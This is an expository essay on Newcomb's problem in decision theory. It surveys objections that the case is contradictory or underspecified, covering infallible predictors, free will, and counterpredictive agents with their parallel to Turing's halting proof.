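# Objections that Newcomb-like test cases are incoherent or underspecified

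## Newcomb's problem and four objections to it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose given what she believes and wants. Before she chooses, someone with an excellent record of predicting people has forecast her choice and set the rewards according to that forecast. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, invented the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Decision theorists have since built many Newcomb-like cases, in which a choice is evidence about something it does not cause, usually because somebody predicted the choice. They use these cases to test their theories, and if a theory recommends a foolish choice in one of them, they count that against the theory. Critics reply that the fault is often in the case, because some cases could not happen and others omit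 a fact on which the answer depends.

### The choice and the two arguments

You stand before two boxes. One holds $1,000, which you can see. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A being has already predicted your choice, and you have enormous confidence in its powers. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know all this, and the being knows that you know it.

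Nozick suggested that the predictor might be God, or a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. It has correctly predicted many of your earlier choices, and the choices of many other people who faced these same boxes. Nozick concluded that its prediction about you is "almost certainly" correct. He did not say that it must be correct, and he gave no probability.

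The payoffs are these:

| | The predictor foresaw one-boxing | The predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two arguments support opposite choices. According to the dominance argument, the million is already in the box or it is not, and in either case taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off. Nozick pressed the point in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the March 1974 *Scientific American* column that Gardner gave him to answer readers' letters. Suppose the far side of the opaque box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. That seems to make no difference to what you should do, and whatever the onlooker sees, she knows that you would gain by taking both.

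The expected-utility argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If you take both boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, so you almost certainly leave with $1,000. If you take one, you almost certainly leave with $1 million. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected utility, so you should take one.

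Many of Gardner's readers thought they could rebut the dominance argument by restricting when dominance reasoning applies. Such reasoning plainly goes wrong in some situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. The readers proposed comparing options column by column only when the probabilities of the columns are the same whichever option you take, which they are not in Newcomb's problem. And if one relabels the columns "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect", neither option dominates, because one-boxing pays $1,000,000 to two-boxing's $1,000 in the first column, and nothing to two-boxing's $1,001,000 in the second.

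Nozick considered this restriction in his original essay and rejected it, for a reason that has shaped the debate since. He described a man who knows that his father was either S, who died in his thirties of an inherited disease, or T, who did not carry the gene. The gene also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be a sign that S was his father. Nozick called such reasoning "perfectly wild". The career is evidence about the father but cannot change who he was. On this view, a correlation between act and state gives no reason to set dominance aside unless the act influences the state. Nozick did not think the parallel settled Newcomb's problem. He wrote that anyone who offers a clear case as a guide to a hard one must also explain why the hard one is less clear,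 and that the explanation must not itself give a reason to decide the two differently.

### Three theories

Two theories of rational choice grew out of the two arguments. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, writes them in matching form. Let A be an act, let S₁, S₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains and none of which the act influences, and let V(Sᵢ & A) be the value of doing A in state Sᵢ. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should do whatever would be the best news, which means choosing the act with the highest value of

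Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · V(Sᵢ & A),

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of the state given that you perform the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. The quantity to maximise is then

Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) · V(Sᵢ & A).

The only change is that the probabilities no longer depend on the act.

To apply EDT, let *a* be the predictor's accuracy, assume it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and count each dollar as equally valuable. One-boxing yields the million with probability *a* and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 1,000,000*a*. Two-boxing yields $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the predictor was wrong, so its expected value is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *a*). The two are equal when 2,000,000*a* = 1,001,000, which gives *a* = 0.5005. An agent who follows EDT takes one box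 whenever *a* is above that figure. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

The threshold is so close to 0.5 because the visible prize is much smaller than the hidden one. For a hidden prize *m* and a visible prize *n*, the threshold is (*m* + *n*)/2*m*, so a visible prize of $500,000 would raise it to 0.75. Many of Gardner's readers worked out the 0.5005 for themselves and saw no problem left to solve. Nozick pointed out that the threshold also depends on how the value of money to you changes as you get more of it.

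The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect what CDT recommends. Let *p* be your probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Causal decision theorists write their formula in several ways. Robert Stalnaker, for instance, weighted outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I took both boxes, the box would turn out to be full", and David Lewis weighted them by the probability of hypotheses about what depends causally on what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions agree about Newcomb's problem.

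Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent's decision procedure is the method that turns her beliefs and aims into a choice. Under FDT, she should choose as if she were fixing the output of that procedure wherever someone runs or models it. An accurate predictor models it, so an agent who follows FDT imagines the prediction changing along with her choice, and she takes one box.

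### How people answer

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. He reported that almost everyone found it "perfectly clear and obvious what should be done", but that they split almost evenly over the answer (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*).

Professional philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, 1,071 gave an opinion on it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports 39.0 percent for two boxes, 31.2 percent for one box and 30.8 percent for other answers. Another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The 48 decision theorists in the sample favoured two boxes by a much wider margin, 73 percent to 21, according to an online commentary, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. The "other" group also includes respondents who were undecided or who accepted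 a combination of views, so its size does not show how many people think the problem is defective.

The letters Gardner received give a better idea of how many people object to the case itself. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and five recommended some form of cheating. The other 17, about one in nine of all the readers, rejected the question. Thirteen of them thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the predictor cannot exist because supposing that it does leads to a logical contradiction.

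### Four charges

Nozick sorted the readers who thought the conditions could not be realised into two groups. Some held that the situation was physically impossible. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, argued that the being would have to gather information faster than light to know every signal that would reach your eyes before you chose. Others held that it was also inconsistent, because near-certain prediction rules out free will while the problem assumes a genuine choice. Later critics have added further complaints, four of which are often grouped loosely as the claim that the problem "makes no sense": that the case is contradictory, that it is incomplete, that it rewards something other than the choice, and that no one could have good reason to believe they were in it.

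Contradiction is the most damaging of these objections if a critic can prove it, because when a case's stipulations cannot all be true together, there is no situation in which to ask what anyone should do. To answer the objection, a defender needs only one consistent story in which every stipulation holds, however unlikely. If nobody can find one, the defender can still ask which stipulation causes the problem and whether a weaker version would do. For example, an argument against a predictor who cannot err may not apply to Nozick's version, in which the prediction is "almost certainly" correct.

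A consistent story does not answer the charge of incompleteness, because critics who make this charge accept that such stories exist but object that there are too many and that they call for different choices. Some of Gardner's readers said that their answer would depend on when the being made its prediction. They would take both boxes if it did so before they began to think about them, but if it did so afterwards, they would do their best to settle on one-boxing so that the being could detect this. Nozick did not specify when the prediction was made relative to this thinking. He did fill another gap by stipulating that the opaque box is empty for anyone the being expects to choose by some random event.

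Even specialists complete the story in different ways. In the collection that Gallow reviews, José Luis Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. James Joyce sets five conditions of his own. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that you should regard your choice as causing the earlier prediction, and on that reading the two theories agree. A defender has to supply the missing fact or show that the answer doesn't depend on it. Some omissions don't matter, such as the colour of the boxes, and a causal decision theorist will say that the timing of the prediction hardly matters either, provided that it came before the act.

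The complaint about rewards is a different kind of objection, because the people who raise it usually have a firm view of what you should do. When told that one-boxers end up rich, causal decision theorists often reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They accept that the case is possible and is described fully enough to yield an answer, which is to take both boxes, but they deny that the winnings show who chose well. Nozick found the same firmness among his correspondents. Those who accepted the dominance argument expected to leave with only $1,000 and still thought it best to take both boxes. A proof that the story is consistent would not help either side, so answering the objection requires looking at what the payoffs depend on. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds to the predicted act and not to the reasoning behind it, which in their view makes the problem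 fair.

The remaining objection concerns belief. The formulas above all use the agent's own probabilities, so a test case has to describe what the agent believes as well as the boxes. Nozick stipulates that the agent has enormous confidence in the being and cites its record in support. A critic can accept that such a being might exist and still doubt that any record a person could actually examine would justify that confidence about her own next choice. The only useful reply is to describe the evidence and ask what it supports.

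The critic disputes whether an agent can reasonably believe that she faces such a predictor. Showing that the predictor exists would not settle this, since there might still be nobody with reason to trust it. The agent's belief also does not have to be true for her to face the decision. Gallow mentions Calvinists, who take resisting temptation as a sign that God chose them for heaven long ago. Their theology may be false, but because they believe it, every temptation presents them with a Newcomb-like choice.

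The four objections differ from the complaint that the case is far-fetched. A case is far-fetched if, given our surroundings, we do not expect to meet it, and incoherent if its own description is flawed. Even Fredericks's objection from the speed of light, if it succeeds, shows only that the laws of physics forbid a predictor who needs to know everything that will reach your eyes, not that the description contradicts itself. The puzzle also does not require such a capable predictor, since EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

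The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that decision theory should address every possible decision problem, realistic or not, and adds that realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are plentiful. Bermúdez disputes the second claim. He thinks that in real life you could learn enough about the prediction beforehand that your choice would give you no further evidence about it, and then EDT and CDT would agree. But this dispute is about how often such cases arise, and a case can be coherent even if it never arises.

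There is also a good reason why the test cases are odd. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the three theories agree in simple settings, where events are correlated with an act only when the act causes them. A case that separates the theories has to break that pattern, and most everyday decisions do not. People may reasonably trust their instincts less about alien psychologists than about exams. That weakens one kind of evidence about the right answer but leaves open whether a right answer exists.

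Each case below best illustrates one of the four objections, and that objection determines whether the case works as told, works after repair, or fails.

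## A predictor who cannot be wrong

The charge of contradiction is easiest to make against a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor cannot be wrong. Philosophers call such a predictor infallible and call this version the limit case. The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Nozick's version, where the predictor is almost certainly right, but two of the four outcomes are now impossible because they require a wrong prediction. A player can't leave with $1,001,000, which requires taking both boxes when the predictor predicted one-boxing, or with nothing, which requires taking one box when the predictor predicted two-boxing.

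Fischer (2001), in a critical notice of Jordan Howard Sobel's book *Puzzles for the Will*, distinguishes an infallible predictor from an inerrant one. An inerrant predictor never makes a mistake but could have made one. An infallible predictor makes no mistake in any possible situation. An observer would see both predict correctly every time.

### The argument from free will

The argument that the limit case contradicts itself has five steps.

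1. The predictor has already foreseen one of the two acts, and nothing you do now can change which.
2. The prediction cannot be false.
3. So the only act you can perform is the one the predictor foresaw.
4. You have a choice only if you can perform either act.
5. So you have no choice, although the case says that you do.

Don Locke accepted the argument's central step in 1978. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig 1987) quotes him as writing that once an absolutely infallible predictor has made one prediction, the chooser can no more choose differently than the predictor can now predict differently. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit had gone almost as far in 1972. They thought such a being's existence would be evidence that free choice is an illusion, though one we have to act on, and they still advised taking one box.

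The move from step 2 to step 3 looks like a familiar fallacy. It is necessary that if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, you take one box, but it does not follow that if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, you take one box necessarily. (Similarly, it is necessary that all bachelors are unmarried, but any given bachelor could have married.) Craig, a philosopher of religion who wants to reconcile human freedom with God's foreknowledge, relies on this distinction. He argues that God's foreknowledge of your choice implies that you will not choose otherwise, but not that you could not. He quotes James Cargile's remark that the player is free and "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

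But step 1 supplies the missing premise, so pointing out the fallacy does not refute the argument. If the prediction is outside your control, and acting against it is impossible, then acting against it seems to be outside your control too. A defender who accepts step 4 therefore has to deny step 1, as Craig does. He holds that if you were to take both boxes, God would have believed all along that you would. In his view, God knows every true statement, including those about the future, and your act makes the statement about it true. God's past belief therefore depends on your act, although your act does not cause it.

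This is more convincing for statements than for the contents of boxes. A statement about tomorrow may well be true because of what happens tomorrow, but whether a box contains a million dollars today is a physical fact about today. Fischer raises a similar difficulty about God's mind. If God's beliefs are states that represent the world, as human beliefs are, then his past beliefs are as fixed as anyone else's. The alternative is that God apprehends the future directly, but Fischer thinks every event would then affect the past.

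The disagreement is about how to evaluate conditionals. To judge what would happen if you took both boxes, David Lewis holds the past fixed and changes only the act, so the million stays where it is. Terence Horgan holds the predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the past differ, so the million was never there. Horgan argued that his rule suits the problem because the player is virtually certain that the predictor has not erred, but he later conceded that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate". Craig thinks he conceded too much, and adds that an infallible predictor makes Horgan's special rule unnecessary, since there is no possible situation in which the million is in the box and you take both. Step 1 is therefore disputed, but the objector makes no obvious mistake in relying on it.

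### Schlesinger's well-wisher

George Schlesinger reached a contradiction by a different route. According to the website Creature and Creator, he held in 1974 that you should take both boxes because voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable. His argument, as Craig reports it, starts from Nozick's onlooker, who can see into the opaque box from behind. In Schlesinger's version, she is a friend who always advises you to do what is in your best interests. Whatever she sees in the box, she wants you to take both, so you know what she would say even though you cannot hear her.

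Suppose one-boxing is the right choice. Then it is in your best interests to ignore a friend who always recommends what is in your best interests. Schlesinger concluded that the case for one-boxing contradicts itself. He thought the predictor would have to agree with the friend, because if asked whether you would lose anything by taking both boxes, the predictor would truthfully answer no.

Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, argues that the clash proves the story impossible, because a possible story cannot lead to a contradiction. Anyone can put two boxes in front of a player, so the part he gives up is the claim that the predictor is "virtually infallible", which nobody observed and which we only inferred from past successes. If he is right, his objection applies to Nozick's original case as well as the limit case, because Nozick's predictor is also virtually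 infallible.

Schlesinger's argument does not show that the story is impossible. The friend's advice repeats the dominance argument, which a causal decision theorist can accept without contradiction. Suppose the predictor foresees that you will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. Your friend sees this and hopes you will take both. You do, and you go home with $1,000. All the stipulations hold. To derive a contradiction, Schlesinger must also assume that one-boxing is the right choice, and then he has shown only that two principles of choice conflict, as Nozick said when he published the problem.

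A follower of EDT can also resist the charge that EDT contradicts itself. The friend already knows what is in the box, so she learns nothing about it from your act, but you don't know, and your act is the best evidence you have. "In your best interests" can mean best given what she knows or best given what you know, and the contradiction disappears once the two are kept apart. Even so, you are certain what a better-informed friend would advise, and in ordinary life that is usually an excellent reason to do it. The friend's advice is therefore a real difficulty for one-boxers, but it is no reason to think that the predictor cannot exist.

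An infallible predictor makes the friend's position even odder. Craig points out that once she looks into the box, she knows what you are about to do, so she can be pleased or sorry but has nothing left to hope for. If she told you what she saw, you could try to prove the prediction wrong, but that would be a different case. Sayan and Çağatay (*Logical and Nomological Obstacles to Foreknowledge of the Future*, 2019) argue that infallible foretellers cannot exist, but their argument concerns foretellers who tell people the prediction, which Newcomb's predictor does not do.

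### Choosing what someone has foreseen

Compatibilists, who believe that a choice can be free even if earlier facts settled what it would be, dispute step 4. On their view, you make a choice when you weigh the reasons and would have acted differently if they had struck you differently. A predictor who foresees the result has foreseen your reasoning, but you still have to do that reasoning. Nozick leaned this way in Gardner's column, where he answered readers who thought that prediction rules out choice. He said their argument would be hard to make work, because what the being predicts appears to be a choice.

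Nozick supported the point with a comparison to belief. C. S. Lewis had argued that nobody can rationally believe in determinism, because if it is true, something caused the belief. Nozick answered that the causes may "go through" reasons. A person might be made so that only good arguments convince her, and her beliefs would be no worse for having causes. You know that there is a magazine in front of you only if its presence helps explain why you believe it is there. If facts can cause beliefs without undermining them, perhaps the fact that one act is better than another can cause you to do it without undermining your choice. Nozick offered this as a hint rather than a theory of freedom, and he admitted that it is hard to extend to people who act wrongly.

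He also denied that predictability implies determinism. If causes could run backwards in time, an uncaused decision might produce an earlier prediction of itself. Determinism doesn't guarantee predictability either, since the laws of nature might fix every event and still be impossible to use to compute what will happen.

Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991) describes a case of perfect correlation. A traveller crossing a plain comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, presses a hand against it and feels flesh. The universe is symmetric, and an exact double stands on the other side, making every movement the traveller makes. The traveller infers that the universe is deterministic. This delights him, since he has never thought that determinism conflicts with freedom. He wonders whether he has twice the power he thought he had, rather than feeling powerless.

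Sobel is not persuaded by this sort of reply. He imagines that you must leave a room by one of two doors, and you are sure that one of them is sealed shut. You can wonder which door you will leave by, and hope it has the better prize behind it, but you cannot deliberate about which to leave by. Sobel thinks a player who is sure that the predictor is infallible is in the same position. Fischer replies that although having a choice requires alternatives, making one does not. He thinks you can still ask which door you have most reason to choose, and reach a judgement, while knowing that only one will open.

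Sobel's comparison is also weaker than it looks. A sealed door can stop you from carrying out a choice you have already made. You choose the left-hand door and push, but it doesn't move. In the limit case, the prediction matches your decision but doesn't stop you from carrying it out, whether you decide to take one box or both.

Frankfurt cases give Fischer's distinction independent support. In a typical case, someone will make you act in a certain way if you show any sign of doing otherwise, but you act that way for your own reasons, so he never steps in. Many people judge that you made the choice and are responsible for it, although you could not have done anything else. If they are right, step 4 is false. In a later paper, Ahmed uses these cases against two-boxers. Two-boxers often explain why one-boxers end up so much richer by saying that two-boxers never had the opportunity to make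 more than $1,000. Ahmed argues that they can't say this if they also accept what advocates of Frankfurt cases typically claim about the opportunities the agent lacks.

### From 99.9999 percent to 100

Suppose the limit case is coherent. Many people feel that it is easier, and that even a committed two-boxer should take one box if the predictor is certain to be right. If they are right, a one-in-a-million chance of error would be enough to change the two-boxer's choice back to both boxes.

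Neither EDT nor CDT gives any support to such a jump. Under EDT, with each dollar counting equally, the values are these:

| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Both boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 99.9999% | $999,999 | $1,001 | $998,998 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, with the standard payoffs, raising the predictor's accuracy from 99.9999% to 100% adds two dollars to one-boxing's expected advantage of almost a million. Causal decision theory ignores the predictor's accuracy, so Lewis recommended taking both boxes even when the predictor is infallible.

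Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to treat infallibility as making a difference, and that the temptation to do so is a well-documented cognitive illusion. This is probably the certainty effect, the tendency to care much more about removing the last one percent of a risk than about removing one percent from the middle. The economist Maurice Allais described choices of this kind in 1953. Ahmed uses "infallible" to mean that the predictor is certainly *actually* correct, which in Fischer's terms is an inerrant predictor about whom you have no doubts. His argument therefore does not directly address a predictor for whom error is impossible.

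Nozick has a reputation for believing that certainty changes the answer. Fischer once thought Nozick had at least suggested this, but withdrew the claim after Sobel pointed out that Nozick never explicitly discussed how the two kinds of predictor are related. In a passage Craig quotes from the 1969 essay, Nozick considers a predictor who looks into the future and sees what you do. Such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander watching you choose, and Nozick's advice is "You take only what is in the second box." That advice depends on how the predictor works, and it would be the same even if a bystander might misjudge one player in a hundred.

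Fischer thinks the right choice changes when the predictor is infallible rather than merely inerrant. He begins from the principle that you can do only what is compatible with the actual past. With an inerrant predictor, both acts are compatible with the past whether or not the million is there. You should take both boxes because doing so is better in either case. With an infallible predictor, only one act is compatible with each past, so you can't compare the two acts while holding the past fixed, as the dominance argument requires. Fischer concludes that you should choose one box because, although you don't know which act is open to you, you would be far better off if it were one-boxing.

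Sobel objects that Fischer's principle makes every choice rational, because whatever you do is the only option you had and therefore the best one. Fischer answers that the player does not know which option that is, and should base her choice on what she cannot rule out. That seems right as far as it goes, but Fischer's advice then depends on comparing a past in which the million is there with one in which it is not. Two-boxers refuse to make that comparison when the predictor is merely reliable.

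Even if both of Fischer's verdicts are correct, the jump between them is hard to act on, because you cannot tell from a record of successes whether the predictor is infallible or only inerrant. Suppose you are unsure and weigh the two verdicts by what is at stake. One-boxing gains you $999,000 if the predictor is infallible and costs you $1,000 if it is only inerrant, so you should take one box once you give infallibility a probability above one in a thousand, which is far from certainty. A rational verdict may therefore change if the possible outcomes change or the predictor works differently, but it cannot change merely because a probability rises the last millionth to certainty.

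### The premise about freedom

The objection depends on the claim that you have a choice only if you could act either way given exactly the same past, including the prediction. Without this claim, the objection doesn't identify a contradiction. People who accept the claim have good reason to call the limit case incoherent, but they must also say that nobody in a deterministic world ever chooses anything, so their complaint is hardly specific to Newcomb's problem.

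The argument fails against Nozick's version, whichever view of freedom is correct, because step 2 is false in that version. If the predictor is right 99.9999 percent of the time, you can still take either one box or both, whichever prediction it has made. A critic of that version needs a stronger premise about freedom or a different objection.

Critics have recently tried both. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) argues that Newcomb's problem never happens and that anyone who believes they are in it should think again. The post opens with J. L. Mackie's statement that the paradoxical situation "simply cannot occur", which Mackie concluded after working through the ways a predictor might succeed. It also credits José Luis Bermúdez with showing that the problem, as Ahmed construes it, is not a decision problem. Bermúdez's conclusion resembles step 5, but it depends on Ahmed's reading of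 the problem and does not follow merely from the choice having been predicted.

A bolder version of the objection, found in online discussion, says that an act is not free if somebody can predict it better than chance however hard you try to prevent them. On this view, if a rival could usually predict which side of the bed you would get out of, even when you would lose a large bet if they were right, you would not be choosing freely. The objection would then apply to fallible predictors too. But people are bad at behaving randomly, and a rival who exploits your habits shows only that you are bad at hiding them. You could still have used the other side on any given morning. The test also does not fit one-boxers, because they want the predictor to be right about them and so are not trying to defeat the prediction.

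Anyone who thinks that a choice can be both settled in advance and made for reasons can therefore accept the case of an infallible predictor as described. Those who think that choosing requires open alternatives have to reject it and return to a predictor who is only almost certainly right.

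## An agent that does the opposite of what is predicted

Another objection tries to find a contradiction in Newcomb's problem without assuming anything about freedom. Suppose the player can find out what the predictor foresaw, and always does the opposite. Then no prediction about her can be right, however much the predictor knows. Philosophers call such a player counterpredictive. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that flashes red when fed the prediction "green" and green when fed the prediction "red". A short computer program could do the same, even in a world where the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

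### The diagonal argument

Let *p* be the prediction that the predictor announces, which is either "one box" or "both boxes", and let *f*(*p*) be what the player does when she hears it. A counterpredictive player follows this rule:

*f*(*p*) = the option other than *p*.

An announcement of *p* is true only if she then does *p*, so the predictor needs a fixed point of *f*, meaning a *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. This player's *f* has none, because she takes both boxes if the predictor announces "one box" and takes one if it announces "both boxes".

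Most players' responses do have one. With two options, there are only four ways to respond to an announcement:

| Type of player | Hears "one box" | Hears "both boxes" | True announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | One box | One box | "One box" |
| Always takes both | Both boxes | Both boxes | "Both boxes" |
| Complies | One box | Both boxes | Either |
| Defies | Both boxes | One box | None |

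Only the defiant player makes a true announcement impossible. A player who complies makes the predictor right whatever it announces.

Announcing a probability does not help. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a rebel called Bob and a machine that predicts his acts with 99 percent accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. Bob refuses to do an act if he sees that the machine gives it a probability of 50 percent or more, and does it if he sees a lower figure.

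Alan Turing used the same construction to prove that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt or run for ever. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), points out the parallel. Step by step, it runs as follows:

| Step | Turing's proof | The counterpredictive player |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | A program H correctly answers whether any given program will halt | A predictor correctly announces what any given player will do |
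| Build | A program D that asks H about D itself | A player who hears the prediction about herself |
| Reverse | D runs for ever if H answers "halts", and halts if H answers "runs for ever" | She takes both boxes if she hears "one box", and one box if she hears "both boxes" |
| Compare | H's answer about D is wrong | The announcement about her is wrong |
| Conclude | No program is right about every program | No predictor can announce the truth to every player |

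The name "diagonal" comes from a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's description. D reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each program is paired with its own description.

The parallel has a gap at the second step. Since H is a program, Turing could put a copy of it inside D, so nobody has to tell D what H would answer. A player in front of two boxes has no such copy of the predictor, so somebody has to tell her the prediction, or she has to be able to work it out.

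Neither argument makes the outcome unknowable. D either halts or runs forever, and some program that D never consults may correctly predict which. Similarly, an onlooker who says nothing to the player can foresee what she will do if he knows what the predictor is about to announce and that she will do the opposite.

### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (2025), traces the argument to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that no predictor inside the physical world can foresee everything in it. Popper relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He also argued that once a system gets information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's behaviour, so the two form a single system and the predictor has to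 predict itself. Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, introduces a chooser with a motive to defy prediction. She is rational, and she values surprising the predictor more than the difference between her best and worst options. She also knows all the information the predictor has about her and can work out what it implies before she has to choose. Suppose this information correctly implies that she will pick a certain option. She works out the implication and picks something else, which contradicts the supposition. So the information either contains a falsehood or implies no prediction of her choice.

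Nobody announces a prediction in Scriven's version. He thought this made his result much stronger than the familiar point that publishing a forecast can spoil it: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not". A psychologist can avoid spoiling a forecast by keeping it to himself, but he cannot make a true forecast about Scriven's chooser even in secret.

Scriven was less careful about forecasts of frequencies. If a psychologist concludes that you will choose from the first half of a list *r* percent of the time, Scriven says, you can do so 100 − *r* percent of the time instead. But this rule has a fixed point at 50 percent, where the forecast comes true. More generally, if the actual frequency varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast between 0 and 100 percent must be correct. Herbert Simon had shown that pollsters can sometimes publish an exact forecast that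 comes true even though it sways voters. Scriven replied with the good point that voters' behaviour may jump at 50 percent, where the predicted winner changes, and a function that jumps need not have a fixed point.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis, later a leading causal decision theorist, and Jane Richardson found a gap in Scriven's main proof. They point out that the predictor's failure is significant only if the predictor has enough time and computing power to finish its calculation. The chooser also has to finish hers, or she will not know which prediction to defy. How much calculation each of them needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time and computing power at once. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

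The predictor and the chooser may not both be able to finish their calculations. Suppose the predictor can find out what the chooser will do only by running through the chooser's whole calculation, and the chooser can find out the prediction only by running through the predictor's. If each needs at least one step more than the other takes, they cannot both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser doesn't learn the prediction and so cannot deliberately do the opposite, and the prediction succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess.

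Lewis and Richardson agree that no predictor could beat a chooser with unlimited time to calculate. But if the chooser can have unlimited time, so can the predictor, and then either both finish, as the Compatibility Premise requires, or both calculate for ever. They deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. They also reject the common suggestion that the predictor could succeed by working out its prediction and then reversing it. A chooser with enough time will duplicate and defy whatever final prediction it reaches, after any number of reversals.

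Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it. They deny that a single chooser could defeat every predictor, which is what they take Scriven to want. Scriven's own comparison with Gödel supports only the weaker claim. Gödel showed that each system of a certain kind has some formula that it cannot prove, but a stronger system may prove that formula.

### Predictors inside the world

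If someone tells the agent the prediction, she doesn't have to calculate it, so it no longer matters which calculation finishes first. Rummens and Cuypers, who revived the subject in 2010, therefore made disclosure one of their conditions. According to Takács, they derived that even a predictor with unlimited knowledge and computing power fails whenever it is part of the same universe as the agent, the agent learns the prediction, and she does the opposite.

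They contrasted this embedded predictor with an external one, which watches the universe without being part of it. Suppose the embedded predictor, having no true answer to give, announces "red" by default, and the device flashes green. The external predictor can foresee both events, because its prediction is not an event in the universe and the device cannot react to it. The embedded predictor may know just as much, including that it will announce "red" and the device will flash green. It still cannot truthfully announce "green", because the device would then flash red.

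Ismael asks how a device can defy prediction if earlier events determine everything that happens. A predictor that knew the laws and the state of the world should be able to calculate the device's output. Part of her answer is that determinism does not guarantee that such a predictor could exist inside the world. However many facts it collected, it would also need to know that there were no others, because something it had missed could still interfere. Under relativity, the events that together determine what happens here tomorrow include some so far away that no signal from them could have reached us by today.

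The other part of Ismael's answer applies even to a predictor with all the information it needs. When the predictor has to reveal its prediction, the prediction becomes one of the causes of the event being predicted. She calls this an interference effect. Someone forecasting the tides in New Zealand can ignore such effects, but someone forecasting an election or the stock market often can't. The effects can also help the predictor. For example, if it is asked what answer it is about to display, it will be right whatever it displays.

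Dorst thinks it is not enough to say that the predictor can never know the whole state of the world. The predictor might guess the state correctly and calculate the rest from the laws, so we would still need to know why having a device in its future that defies its prediction guarantees that its guess is wrong. Dorst thinks the best explanation is that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, so an embedded predictor with such a device in its future cannot yet know the laws. Garrett and Joaquin think there is nothing to explain, because it is impossible for a predictor that is always right to reveal its prediction to a working device that always defies it. Newcomb's problem does not depend on who is right, because all three agree that this combination is impossible.

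Takács reports that Gijsbers explains the paradox logically, deriving it from Turing's result about halting and regarding it as inseparable from the impossibility of self-prediction. The parallel with Turing is close, but limits on computation do not seem to cause the paradox. Ismael's device computes something trivial, and even a predictor that could solve the halting problem would fail to announce the device's output correctly.

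A theorem by the physicist David Wolpert makes this independence explicit. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, represents a predictor by two functions on the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe. For each history *u*, *X*(*u*) is how someone sets up the predictor, including the question it has to answer, and *Y*(*u*) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The predictor can infer a quantity Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?"

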